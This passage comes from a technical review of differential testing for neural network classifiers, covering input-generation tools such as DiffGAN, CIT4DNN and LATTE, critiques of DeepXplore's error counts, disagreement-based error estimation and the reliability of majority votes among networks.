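To compare networks *N* and *N*′, let *c* be the answer of *N*′ on the seed *i*₀. A new image *i* gets an infinitely bad score if *N* outputs *c*. Otherwise its score is

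(2 + *N*(*i*)[*c*] − *N*′(*i*)[*c*]) · |*E*(*i*) − *E*(*i*₀)|,

where *E* converts an image into its code. Lower scores are better. The factor in brackets lies between 1 and 3, and is lowest when *N* is certain that the answer is not *c* and *N*′ is certain that it is. The search therefore favours images that are close to the seed and divide the networks strongly.

However, the formula compares the output of *N* on the new image with the output of *N*′ on the old one. Suppose an image is at distance 5 from the seed, and *N* gives *c* a probability of 0.1 while *N*′ gives it 0.9. The score is 1.2 × 5 = 6. Another image, at distance 2, for which both networks give *c* a probability of 0.1, gets a better score of 2 × 2 = 4, even though both networks may output the same new class. A tester should run both networks on the final image before counting it as a disagreement.

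Kang and colleagues tried this on two classifiers of house numbers and showed a few of the resulting images without counting them or comparing SINVAD with another tool. They suggested that if many of the images had grey backgrounds, a tester might infer that one network has trouble with them, but they called their results "far from conclusive". A person would also have to read the digits to find out which network has the trouble, because the house numbers SINVAD generates usually show a digit that differs from the seed's label.

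### Generating inputs without seeds

DiffGAN needs neither weights nor seeds. It makes images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random codes into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images look real. *DiffGAN* trains the GAN on the tester's existing test images, together with rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred and brightness-adjusted copies, so the tester does not need the networks' training data.

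The search starts with 100 random codes of 100 numbers each. Until time runs out, a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II combines and changes them, and the program saves every image on which the two networks disagree. NSGA-II can optimize several objectives at once by favouring codes that no other code beats on all of them, so the tester does not need to set a weight like DeepXplore's λ₂.

One objective is divergence, the Euclidean distance between the networks' lists of class probabilities, plus 1 if their answers differ. Without the extra 1, an image on which the networks agree could score higher than one on which they disagree. Suppose network A outputs (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and B outputs (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). The distance is 0.35, but both choose the same class. On another image, A outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) and B outputs (0.40, 0.45, 0.10, 0.05). They disagree, but the distance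 is only 0.07, which the extra 1 raises to 1.07. Networks that agree always score below 1, so every disagreement ranks above every agreement, which DeepXplore's objective does not guarantee.

The other objective is diversity. The program clusters the images that have already caused disagreements and measures how much a new image differs from the most typical image in the nearest cluster. DeepXplore's measure was an input's distance from its seed, which doesn't show how much the inputs differ from one another.

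The researchers compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, which they modified to save any input that caused a disagreement. They used eight pairs of networks, four for MNIST digits and four for CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracies ranged from 97.0% to 99.6% on digits and from 80.9% to 93.3% on photographs. The table gives the average number of difference-inducing inputs over three runs of three hours each.

| Images | What differs between the networks | Disagreements in the 10,000 test images | DRfuzz | DiffGAN | Ratio |
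|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Architecture | 82 | 4,563 | 10,518 | 2.3 |
| Digits | Training images | 95 | 4,773 | 7,089 | 1.5 |
| Digits | Training algorithm | 268 | 10,198 | 15,543 | 1.5 |
| Digits | Training settings | 112 | 3,596 | 13,388 | 3.7 |
| Photographs | Architecture | 1,993 | 63,663 | 198,807 | 3.1 |
| Photographs | Training images | 618 | 19,821 | 165,041 | 8.3 |
| Photographs | Training algorithm | 959 | 33,396 | 213,774 | 6.4 |
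| Photographs | Training settings | 1,750 | 63,154 | 227,665 | 3.6 |

The paper reports that DiffGAN found four times as many inputs on average, across both datasets and runs of one, two and three hours. The ratio was about 2.7 for digits and 5.3 for photographs. For digits it fell from 3.5 after one hour to 2.3 after three, so a longer test might narrow the gap further.

People accepted a larger share of DiffGAN's images as valid than of DRfuzz's. For digits, the share was between 80% and 91%, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 75% to 82% for DRfuzz. For the two pairs of photograph classifiers checked, it was 78% and 71%, compared with 67% and 58%. The paper's estimates of the number of valid inputs are less reliable. Its estimate for an average two-hour run on the first pair of digit networks is 8,292 valid inputs, but none of the three runs produced more than 8,091 inputs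 in total.

The researchers also had a company label some of the digits so that they could train a program to choose the better network for each image. These labels show how often each network was wrong when the two disagreed. On DiffGAN's valid inputs, the network with the higher test accuracy was right in 59% to 74% of cases and the other network in 12% to 30%. Both were wrong in the remaining 10% to 14%. Trusting the more accurate network is therefore better than guessing, but would still give the wrong answer in at least a quarter of these disagreements.

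The researchers tested each objective's contribution by running DiffGAN for an hour on two pairs of photograph classifiers with one objective at a time. For the first pair, divergence alone produced 109,146 inputs, diversity alone 14,538, and both together 80,700. Variety, measured by how widely the images' features were spread, was 739 for divergence alone, 2,656 for diversity alone and 2,397 for both. Adding the diversity objective reduced the number of disagreements by about a quarter and more than tripled the measured variety. These results are better evidence for a second objective than Pei and colleagues had for neuron coverage.

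Training one GAN took about six minutes for 60,000 digits and ten minutes for 100,000, and a tester can reuse it for any pair of networks that do the same task. These times exclude tuning, which requires training a new GAN for each combination of settings. For each dataset, the researchers also had to judge 1,000 generated images by hand to set the threshold of a filter for invalid images. They suggest using an existing generator for large photographs but have not tested this.

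*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) also works without seeds, but it is designed to cover the generator's codes evenly. It divides each number in a VAE's code into ranges and generates tests that include every combination of ranges for any small group of numbers. With three numbers and four ranges each, there are 64 full combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of ranges. The tool can also restrict the codes to rare ones.

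Dola and colleagues report that the resulting tests are more varied than those of earlier tools and better at finding rare inputs that expose faults. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which presents a rival tool, objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs rather than weaknesses in the networks, and that rare inputs may not expose such weaknesses.

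### Moving a seed towards another class

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, present LATTE, which goes back to seeds but does not optimize anything. It uses a VQ-VAE, a kind of autoencoder that builds its codes from a fixed list of entries (512 in this case). LATTE generates an image in four steps:

1. Convert a seed, such as an image of an 8, into its code.
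2. Pick an image of another class, such as a 9, and convert it too. This image is the anchor.
3. Move the seed's code three tenths of the way towards the anchor's code.
4. Replace each part of the result with the nearest entry in the list, and decode it into an image.

If a number in the code is 2.0 for the seed and 4.0 for the anchor, it becomes 2.6 before the replacement. The tester needs images sorted by class to pick the anchors, but from the networks under test, it needs only their outputs.

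Duan and colleagues tested ten networks on five datasets, two networks for each. They compared LATTE with CIT4DNN and SINVAD on three of the pairs and counted the disagreements among 10,000 generated images, averaged over ten runs:

| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| House numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

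LATTE found 1.8 to 3.8 times as many disagreements as CIT4DNN. Its disagreements also covered more of the 45 possible pairs of conflicting answers, even when the researchers compared equal numbers from each tool. All three tools took 8 to 15 seconds to generate and test 10,000 images, not counting the time to train the generators.

These counts probably overstate how many errors LATTE finds. The two house-number classifiers misclassify 3.8% and 4.4% of ordinary test images, so they can disagree on at most 8.3% of them. They disagreed on half of LATTE's images. The networks may be much worse on unusual digits. Many of the images may also lie between two digits and have no single right answer, since LATTE moves each seed towards another class.

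The paper does not show which explanation is right. No people judged the images, and Duan and colleagues compared how far the tools' images drifted from their seeds only in tests of single networks. In those tests, LATTE's images drifted less than those of SINVAD and another tool, Mimicry, according to a separate network that measures how similar two images are. But low average drift does not rule out ambiguous images. Moving further towards the anchor produced more failures and more drift, as one would expect if some failures came from ambiguity.

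Duan and colleagues tested single networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same kind of check as DLFuzz. LATTE changed the network's answer 9% to 29% more often than Mimicry across all six networks. Some of these counts are uncertain, because the paper reports 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 in its main results but more than 4,300 in a later experiment with the same settings.

They also caution that they compared complete tools, each with its own generator. LATTE's advantage may therefore come partly from its VQ-VAE, which reproduced images better than an ordinary VAE in their tests.

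### Choosing among the tools

The papers' counts do not provide a ranking. DLFuzz's figures depend on how many inputs it takes from each seed, DiffGAN's on running time, and LATTE's on the number of images generated. Nobody has compared DiffGAN and LATTE directly. A tester can more easily choose by the access available and the kind of input needed:

| Tool | Access needed | Search method | Type of input | Main weakness |
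|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Weights of one network | Gradient ascent on pixels | Seed with invisible changes | Misses mistakes the network makes both before and after the change |
| BayesWarp | Weights of one network | Bayesian optimization of the most influential parts of the image | Seed with local changes | Assumes the right answer has not changed |
| DiG-IN | Weights of both networks | Gradient ascent through a diffusion model | New photographic image | Heavy computation; success rate unknown |
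| DRfuzz | Outputs and seeds | Trying changes and repeating those that work | Altered seed | Finds only variations of existing images |
| SINVAD | Outputs and seeds | Genetic algorithm on VAE codes | Redrawn seed | Often changes what the image shows |
| DiffGAN | Outputs and unlabelled images | NSGA-II on GAN codes | New image | Needs a good generator; tested only on small images |
| CIT4DNN | Outputs and a trained VAE | Covering combinations of code ranges | New image, often a rare one | Does not steer towards disagreements |
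| LATTE | Outputs and images sorted by class | One fixed step towards another class | Seed blended with another class | Many images may be ambiguous |

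## Reading the error counts for image, malware and driving networks

In their main experiment, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore from 2,000 randomly chosen test inputs for each of their fifteen networks and counted the difference-inducing inputs it found:

| Task | Network | Reported accuracy | Inputs found from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-1 | 98.33% | 1,073 |
| Digits | LeNet-4 | 98.59% | 1,968 |
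| Digits | LeNet-5 | 98.96% | 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16 | 92.6% | 1,969 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-19 | 92.7% | 1,976 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet50 | 96.43% | 1,996 |
| Driving | DAVE-2, original design | 99.91% | 1,720 |
| Driving | DAVE-2, one layer dropped | 99.94% | 1,866 |
| Driving | DAVE-2, simplified | 99.96% | 1,930 |
| PDF malware | Two hidden layers | 96.15% | 1,103 |
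| PDF malware | Three hidden layers | 96.25% | 789 |
| PDF malware | Four hidden layers | 96.47% | 1,253 |
| Android malware | 200 and 200 neurons | 98.6% | 2,000 |
| Android malware | 50 and 50 neurons | 96.82% | 2,000 |
| Android malware | 200 and 10 neurons | 92.66% | 2,000 |

All of these networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the counts don't show how current networks behave. Newer tools report similar counts, though, and interpreting them raises the same problems.

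### What the program counted

Pei and colleagues describe these figures as counts of "erroneous behaviors", but the program only checks whether the networks' outputs differ. Their conclusion calls the results "potentially erroneous" in one sentence and "erroneous" in the next. They print some examples but do not report checking the inputs to see which were valid or which network was wrong.

Some of the image inputs were probably invalid. The search could only change the lighting, and people accepted just 81% of the digits from Riccio and Tonella's modified DeepXplore. If the same share applied here, about 370 of the 1,968 inputs for LeNet-4 would show no readable digit.

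It is also unclear what a disagreement count for one network means, since a disagreement always involves at least two. The PDF detectors have only two possible answers, so whenever the three disagree, exactly one is outvoted. If Pei and colleagues had gone through 2,000 seeds once and assigned each disagreement to the outvoted detector, the three counts would add up to at most 2,000. They add up to 3,145, so each count probably comes from a separate run in which the search tried to make that one network disagree with the rest. On this reading, the figure for LeNet-4 means that the search succeeded from 98% of the seeds when it tried to make LeNet-4 disagree with the others, though LeNet-4 may still have been right in many of those cases.

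The counts also depend heavily on the settings. In the neuron coverage experiment, 2,000 seed images of digits produced at most 871 disagreements, while the table's counts for the three digit-recognition networks average 1,289. For driving, the table implies a success rate between 86% and 97%, but Matos Júnior and colleagues got 36.6% from the released program when they allowed only lighting changes.

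For Android apps, the counts mostly concern benign apps flagged as malware, a less alarming mistake than the one the paper's summary mentions, malware that passes as benign software. The Android dataset is 95.7% benign, so it cannot fit Pei and colleagues' statement that their test sets hold similar numbers of inputs from each class. A random sample of 2,000 apps would contain only about 86 malicious ones. If an added permission leaves a benign app benign, then at least one detector raised a false alarm in more than 1,900 of the 2,000 disagreements.

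### Steering angles and the guardrail

For the driving networks, Pei and colleagues reported accuracy as 1 − MSE, so the "accuracies" in the table are not shares of correct decisions. MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the steering angle the network outputs and the angle a human driver chose for each photograph in the test data.

For the original design, the MSE is 0.0009, so a typical error is its square root, 0.03. The paper gives no unit. If the angles are in radians, 0.03 is about 1.7 degrees, and measuring the same errors in degrees would raise the MSE to almost 3 and lower the accuracy to −195%. Even a program that always steered straight ahead would score 99% if the human driver's angles were typically about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees.

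The driving counts also depend on how far apart two steering angles must be to count as a disagreement, which Pei and colleagues do not state. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), a second steering network checks the first, and a human supervisor takes over when their angles differ by more than a fixed threshold. A higher threshold means less work for the supervisor but lets more errors through. Without DeepXplore's threshold, readers cannot tell how many of the 1,720 to 1,930 inputs would matter on a road.

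In one pair of road photographs, the network with Nvidia's design steers left for the original and right for a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues write that it "crashes into the guardrail", but the error was a wrong angle for one still photograph. No car crashed, and the paper reports no simulation of what would have happened next. A moving car gets a new angle for every camera frame, so the next few frames might have corrected the mistake. If the light stayed low, the network might instead have repeated it until the car left the road. A tester could find out only by letting the network drive, on a track or in a simulator, so that each output affects what the camera records next.

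The photographs are better evidence of an error than any of the counts, because a reader can see which way the road bends. Pei and colleagues could have checked the other driving inputs almost as easily, since every seed photograph came with the human driver's steering angle and darkening a photograph does not change the road's direction. They could have counted how often a network moved away from the human's angle, but they do not report this figure.

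### Why a count is not an error rate

On ordinary inputs, the disagreement rate and the error rates constrain each other. If two networks have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and disagree on a share *D* of the inputs, and every input has one right answer, then

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ *D* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂.

The upper limit holds because at least one network is wrong whenever the two disagree. The lower limit holds because, if the weaker network makes k more errors than the stronger one, there are at least k inputs on which the weaker one is wrong and the stronger one is right.

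LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 must disagree on at least 63 and at most 271 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Adding LeNet-4, which errs on 1.41%, raises the maximum to 412 images, or 4.1%. This limit applies to ordinary images on which the networks already differ. DeepXplore instead counted the seed images from which a search can reach a disagreement, which is how it could find disagreements starting from between 41% and 98% of its seeds.

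Suppose each seed has 200 possible brightness levels and the networks disagree at one of them. A perfect search would find a disagreement from every seed, even though the networks disagree on only 0.5% of the possible images.

The counts do not rank the networks by accuracy. Among the digit classifiers, LeNet-4 has by far the highest count but the middle error rate. For photographs and driving, the count rises with the reported accuracy. This does not mean that more accurate networks are more fragile. If each count comes from a run that pushed one network away from two others, the count also depends on those two networks and on how quickly the gradient can change the first network's output.

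We cannot apply the inequality to the photographs, because the table gives top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five most probable. DeepXplore compares only the most probable class, so two networks with high top-5 accuracy may often disagree before any search begins. Pei and colleagues do not report how many of their seeds already caused a disagreement.

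A count of disagreements also leaves out the errors that networks share. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), which deals with medical image systems, gives a formula for what a comparison of two systems can catch when there are only two possible answers:

share caught = (only A wrong + only B wrong) / (only A wrong + only B wrong + both wrong).

On the 10,000 PDF test files, the weakest detector is wrong on 385 and the strongest on 353. Pei and colleagues do not report how many files both get wrong. If it were 300, the weakest would be wrong alone on 85 and the strongest alone on 53, so comparing the two would catch 138 of the 438 files that at least one gets wrong, or 32%.

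### Estimating error from disagreement on sampled inputs

Researchers have found ways to estimate error rates, which counts from a search do not provide, from how often networks disagree on inputs that were not selected for disagreement. The simplest method rearranges the lower limit of the inequality as *e*₁ ≤ *e*₂ + *D*. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) applies this to a network whose error is hard to bound mathematically by comparing it with a simpler network that has a good bound. If the simpler network errs on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on 2%, the original network errs on at most 7%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

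With no known error rate to start from, the inequality allows two equally accurate networks with error rate *e* to disagree on anything from 0 to 2*e* of the inputs. In practice, the disagreement rate is often close to *e*. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same design and settings and compared their outputs on unlabelled test data. For ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were:

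| What differs between the two training runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When both networks were trained on the same images, their disagreement rate was slightly too low, as expected if they shared some errors.

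Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training a very large number of malware detectors and collecting all the files that 90% of them label malicious. The group is calibrated if 90% of those files really are malicious. Two detectors picked at random disagree on such a file with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

A single detector errs with the same probability, because it misses a malicious file with probability 0.1 and flags a benign one with probability 0.9:

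0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In a calibrated group, the right answer behaves like one more detector's answer. If only half of the files were malicious, the error rate would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 50%, but the disagreement rate would still be 18%, so the tester could not detect the change without labels.

Calibration may not hold when the inputs differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations of training and test images, but not in three, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

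Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a method that works better on such shifted data. It needs labels for ordinary test inputs but none for the new ones. The tester takes several networks and measures how often each pair agrees on the ordinary inputs and on the new ones. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, the agreement rates often lie close to a line:

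Φ⁻¹(agreement on new inputs) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary inputs) + *b*.

When they do, the networks' accuracies lie close to the same line, so the tester can use *a* and *b* to predict accuracy on the new inputs. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the pairs of networks gave *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs should therefore reach about 88.3% in fog. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

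On ten sets of new inputs, the average error of a refined version of this method ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points, while the plain agreement rate was off by 2.6 to 9 points. The method did worst on tissue images from different hospitals and on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the agreement rates did not lie on a line. A tester can see whether the rates lie on a line without labels, which is a large advantage over the simpler method.

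The networks still have to differ in the right way. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), when testers adapt several copies of one large pretrained model to a task, the line appears reliably only if each copy starts with a different random final layer. Models with different pretraining data can also produce the line.

A more cautious approach is to look for an upper limit on the error rate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), the tester trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on ordinary inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If Δ is the rise in disagreement between the two sets, then

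error on new inputs ≤ error on ordinary inputs + Δ,

provided that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the one the correct answers would give. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the training objectives in earlier work can fail to maximize Δ, which can make the limit too low. Their own objective found a larger Δ in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

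### Why these estimates fail on optimized inputs

The critic method optimizes disagreement, as DeepXplore does, but it changes the critic's weights and not the inputs, so the inputs remain a sample of those the network will receive. DeepXplore keeps an input only if the networks disagree on it, so the disagreement rate among the inputs it keeps is 100% by design.

Suppose a search finds 1,000 valid files on which two malware detectors disagree. Exactly one detector is wrong on each file, so their error rates on these files add up to 100%. The rates could be 50% each, or 95% and 5%. Counting every disagreement as an error by both detectors would wrongly give each a rate of 100%.

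Groups of networks also become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on ordinary test data, as Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that the average disagreement rate is the error rate that the group's own probabilities predict. Checking that prediction on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

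Artificially altered images can still give accurate estimates. Baek and colleagues tested photographs with artificial fog, and their refined estimates were off by only 1.45 points on average. To learn how darkness affects digit classifiers, a tester can darken a random sample of images by random amounts and measure how often the networks disagree. As long as the digits remain readable, that rate is a lower limit on the sum of the networks' error rates for darkened images. The tester can then run a separate search for examples of errors.

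### What a report should state

To make a count of difference-inducing inputs interpretable, a report needs at least five pieces of information. The DeepXplore paper contains some of them:

| What to report | What Pei and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Seeds: how many, how chosen, and how many already caused a disagreement | 2,000 random test inputs per run, but not how many already caused a disagreement |
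| Budget: the limit on steps or time, the changes allowed, and the smallest gap that counts for numerical outputs | Step sizes and allowed changes, but no limit on steps for these runs and no minimum gap between angles |
| Distinct causes: how many different mistakes the inputs reveal | No grouping by cause |
| Validity: what share of the inputs people accept | No human check |
| Confirmed errors: how often each network was wrong | Individual examples only |

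Distinct causes are the hardest to count, because nobody can find the cause of an error by inspecting a network, the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code. A rough substitute is to group inputs by the seed's class, the type of change and the pair of conflicting answers.

Estimating how many inputs are valid and how many are confirmed errors requires human labels, but only for a random sample of the inputs. If people label a random 100 of the 1,968 inputs for LeNet-4 and find it wrong on 60, its error rate on the full set is probably between 50% and 70%. They can use the same labels to measure how often each of the other two networks was wrong.

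## Finding the faulty network by majority vote

Asking people to label thousands of disputed inputs is expensive. With three or more networks, a tester can instead take a majority vote and presume that the network that disagrees with the rest is wrong. Pei and colleagues use such votes to label the inputs DeepXplore generates before retraining on them, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. For networks that output steering angles, the tester would have to compare each angle with the median.

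### How reliable a two-to-one vote is

Two networks cannot settle a disagreement by voting, because each has one vote. Suppose the task has two classes and the networks err independently, A with probability *e*ᴬ and B with probability *e*ᴮ. When they disagree, the probability that A is the faulty one is

*e*ᴬ(1 − *e*ᴮ) / [*e*ᴬ(1 − *e*ᴮ) + *e*ᴮ(1 − *e*ᴬ)].

If the two error rates are equal, this is one half, however accurate the networks are.

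Now take three networks that each err independently with probability *p*, and suppose that C disagrees with A and B. Either C alone is wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)², or A and B are both wrong and C is right, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The probability that C is wrong, given the split, is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*)] = 1 − *p*.

The dissenter is wrong 98% of the time at *p* = 0.02 and 50% of the time at *p* = 0.5, where the vote is no better than a coin toss. At *p* = 0.7, the dissenter is right 70% of the time.

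With more networks, only the margin of the vote matters. If the majority leads by *m* votes, the odds that it is right are

((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵐ to 1.

A five-to-four vote is thus worth no more than a two-to-one vote, because both have a margin of one.

Differences in the networks' accuracy also matter. DeepXplore's three Android malware detectors misclassify 1.4%, 3.18% and 7.34% of ordinary apps. If their errors were independent, the least accurate detector would be wrong in 99.4% of the cases where it disagreed with the other two, but the most accurate would be wrong in only 84.5%.

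A majority vote is more reliable when there are more classes, because two wrong networks form a majority only if they choose the same wrong class. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine digits, a two-to-one majority would be right about 83% of the time even if each network were wrong half the time (*p* = 0.5). In practice wrong answers are not spread evenly, since several networks are likely to classify a badly written 4 as a 9. If all three networks give different answers, there is no majority.

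### Why test accuracy is the wrong number to use

The digit classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested err on 1% to 2% of ordinary images. If their errors were independent, putting 0.02 into the formula would give a 98% chance that the majority is right about a split found among ordinary images. The program that optimizes an input keeps changing it until some network changes its answer, so errors are far more likely on these inputs than on the test set, and nobody knows how much more likely without labels.

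A model that assumes independent errors fits the Android results badly. If three networks err independently, each with probability *p*, they disagree on a share 3*p*(1 − *p*) of two-class inputs. That share is about 6% at *p* = 0.02 and at most 75% for any *p*, but DeepXplore produced a disagreement from all 2,000 seeds.

Even a milder change of inputs can change which network is more accurate. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, give the example of two networks that identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. On the original test data, the first network's accuracy was 75.74% and the second's was 76.60%. On photographs from a different distribution, their accuracies were 76.82% and 65.30%. A tester who gave the second network slightly more weight because of its test score would have favored the less accurate network on the new photographs.

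The formula also assumes independent errors, and measured errors usually overlap. Suppose three malware detectors each err on 300 of 1,000 altered files. The table compares independent errors with errors that tend to occur in pairs:

| Detectors that are wrong | Files, if errors are independent | Files, if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 343 | 500 |
| One | 441 | 150 |
| Two | 189 | 300 |
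| All three | 27 | 50 |
| **Splits in which the dissenter is wrong** | **441 of 630 (70%)** | **150 of 450 (33%)** |

Each detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second one the dissenter is right in two thirds of the splits. Any two detectors err together on 150 files instead of 90, which gives an error consistency of 0.29. Geirhos and colleagues measured higher values, up to 0.79, between image classifiers.

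When the detectors' errors overlap, the vote is also wrong on 350 files, more than any single detector. This is consistent with a general limit on a vote's error rate, given in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). A majority can be wrong only if at least half of the voters are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average. The limit doesn't account for correlation between the voters, although low correlation makes voting useful.

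### How the search chooses the dissenter

DeepXplore picks one network at random and optimizes the input to move that network's prediction away from the seed's class *c* while keeping the others' predictions at *c*. This random choice largely determines which network is outvoted.

The two small classifiers from the earlier worked example, with a third one added, show how this happens. A's score is 2*x*₁, B's is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and C's is 2*x*₂, and each outputs *c* when its score is above 0. All three output *c* at the seed (1, 1). With the same settings as before (a step size of 10, λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term), the first step depends on which network the program picks:

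| Network picked | Input after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.05, 4.15) | A is outvoted two to one |
| B | (2.05, 2.05) | All three still output *c* |
| C | (4.15, −0.05) | C is outvoted two to one |

The vote identifies A as faulty in one run and C in another, although the classifiers and the seed are the same. B can never be outvoted, because its score is the average of the other two and cannot fall below 0 while both of them stay above. None of this depends on the correct answers, which the example does not specify. The number of times a network dissents alone therefore partly measures how often the program picked it and how easily the gradient could change its output.

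The voted label is correct if the networks classified the seed correctly and the search did not change what the image shows. Differential testing was meant to avoid the second assumption. If the search turns a 7 into a 1, the chosen network may be the only one that labels the image 1, and it will be wrongly identified as faulty because it was outvoted.

Riccio and Tonella's human labels give a rough idea of how often a generated image still shows the seed's class. Only about 69 of 100 digits and 41 of 100 house numbers from their modified DeepXplore clearly did, so a vote that always returned that class would have clear human support for only those images. Adding more networks to the search would not help, because the search would keep their predictions at *c* too. A nine-to-one vote would look much stronger than a two-to-one vote but would rest on the same assumption that the image still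 shows *c*.

### Tests of voting against known answers

Researchers have mostly tested voting on ordinary data. Meng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, collected 80 networks from the code-sharing site GitHub and compared their majority votes with the true labels of 10,000 test images per task:

| Images | Networks | Accuracy of single networks | Accuracy of the vote |
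|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 28 | 88.2% to 99.6% | 99.24% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 25 | 90.1% to 93.4% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 27 | 70.1% to 85.3% | 86.13% |

For clothing and photographs, the vote was more accurate than any single network. For digits, the vote was wrong on 76 images and the best network on 41, so when the two disagreed, the network was right more often than the vote. The vote was more reliable when more networks supported it, as expected from the formula for the margin.

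A related method, multiple-implementation testing, uses votes to find programming mistakes in the software that trains classifiers. Srisakaokul, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software*, and an earlier report with the same title, by Alebiosu, Srisakaokul and colleagues, gives detailed results. The researchers collected 20 programs for the *k*-nearest neighbour algorithm, which gives a case the most common label among its closest training examples, and 10 for naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They gave all the programs for one algorithm the same training data and unlabelled cases, and treated a label as correct if at least half of the programs produced it. If two labels tied, they drew no conclusion.

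The detailed results come from 30 cases in a dataset of iris flowers. The votes matched the true species in 57 of 60 comparisons, or 95%. Fourteen programs disagreed with a vote at least once, and the researchers found nine previously unknown faults in seven of them. Their table lists no fault for the other seven, although one of these disagreed with the vote on eight cases. Disagreeing with the vote was thus a useful reason to inspect a program but did not show that it was faulty.

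Alebiosu and colleagues also repeated the vote using only the programs they considered faulty. For nearest neighbours, accuracy stayed at 29 of 30 because the seven programs seldom failed on the same cases. Their table of faults lists only three faulty nearest-neighbour programs, a difference they do not explain. For naive Bayes, which had only four faulty programs, accuracy fell from 28 to 23 of 30 because three of them sometimes gave wrong answers together. They conclude that a vote works reasonably well with enough programs, even if all of them are faulty. This holds only if the programs fail on different cases.

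Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, were much less optimistic. They looked for algorithms that appear in more than one of four widely used libraries (Scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret), and matched the settings as closely as the documentation allowed. This gave 87 pairs of programs that should have behaved alike. They ran each pair on four small datasets and compared the outputs on both the training and the test data, for a total of 696 comparisons.

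The predicted classes differed in 457 comparisons (65.6%), even for many algorithms that involve no randomness. The differences were statistically significant in only 67 comparisons (9.6%), and chance alone would produce about half that many. Some came from tiny differences in scores. In one case, one library gave a class a score of 0.499 and another gave it 0.501, which changed the predicted class.

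Herbold and Tunkel suggest several reasons besides bugs why programs might disagree. Published descriptions of an algorithm may leave details open, libraries may have undocumented fixed settings, and programmers may round or reorder calculations to save time. Two different straight lines can also separate the training data equally well, so two correct programs can classify a new case differently. Herbold and Tunkel did not trace the differences to their causes, which would have required a close study of all four libraries. They found relatively few cases in which one program disagreed with all the others. Usually several disagreed with each other, so no single program was obviously at fault.

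These results concern training software, so a tester should apply them to networks with care. If two correct programs classify a flower differently, at least one of the resulting classifiers is wrong about the flower, even though neither program has a bug. Conversely, a bug can make a program name the right species when the algorithm should have produced the wrong one. In multiple-implementation testing, the expected output is whatever the algorithm should produce, even if it is wrong about the flower.

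Direct evidence about votes on DeepXplore's inputs is scarce. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's released code on digits and observed that comparing networks missed errors that all the networks made and flagged several correct inputs as errors. They give no figures.

### Other ways to decide which network is wrong

A tester can replace or supplement the vote in several ways:

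| Method | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight votes by confidence | None, if the networks report probabilities | The search has already changed the probabilities |
| Weight votes by estimated skill | Several networks and many unlabelled inputs | Networks that share errors get high weights |
| Ask networks not used in the search | Finding or training more networks | They may share errors with the tested ones |
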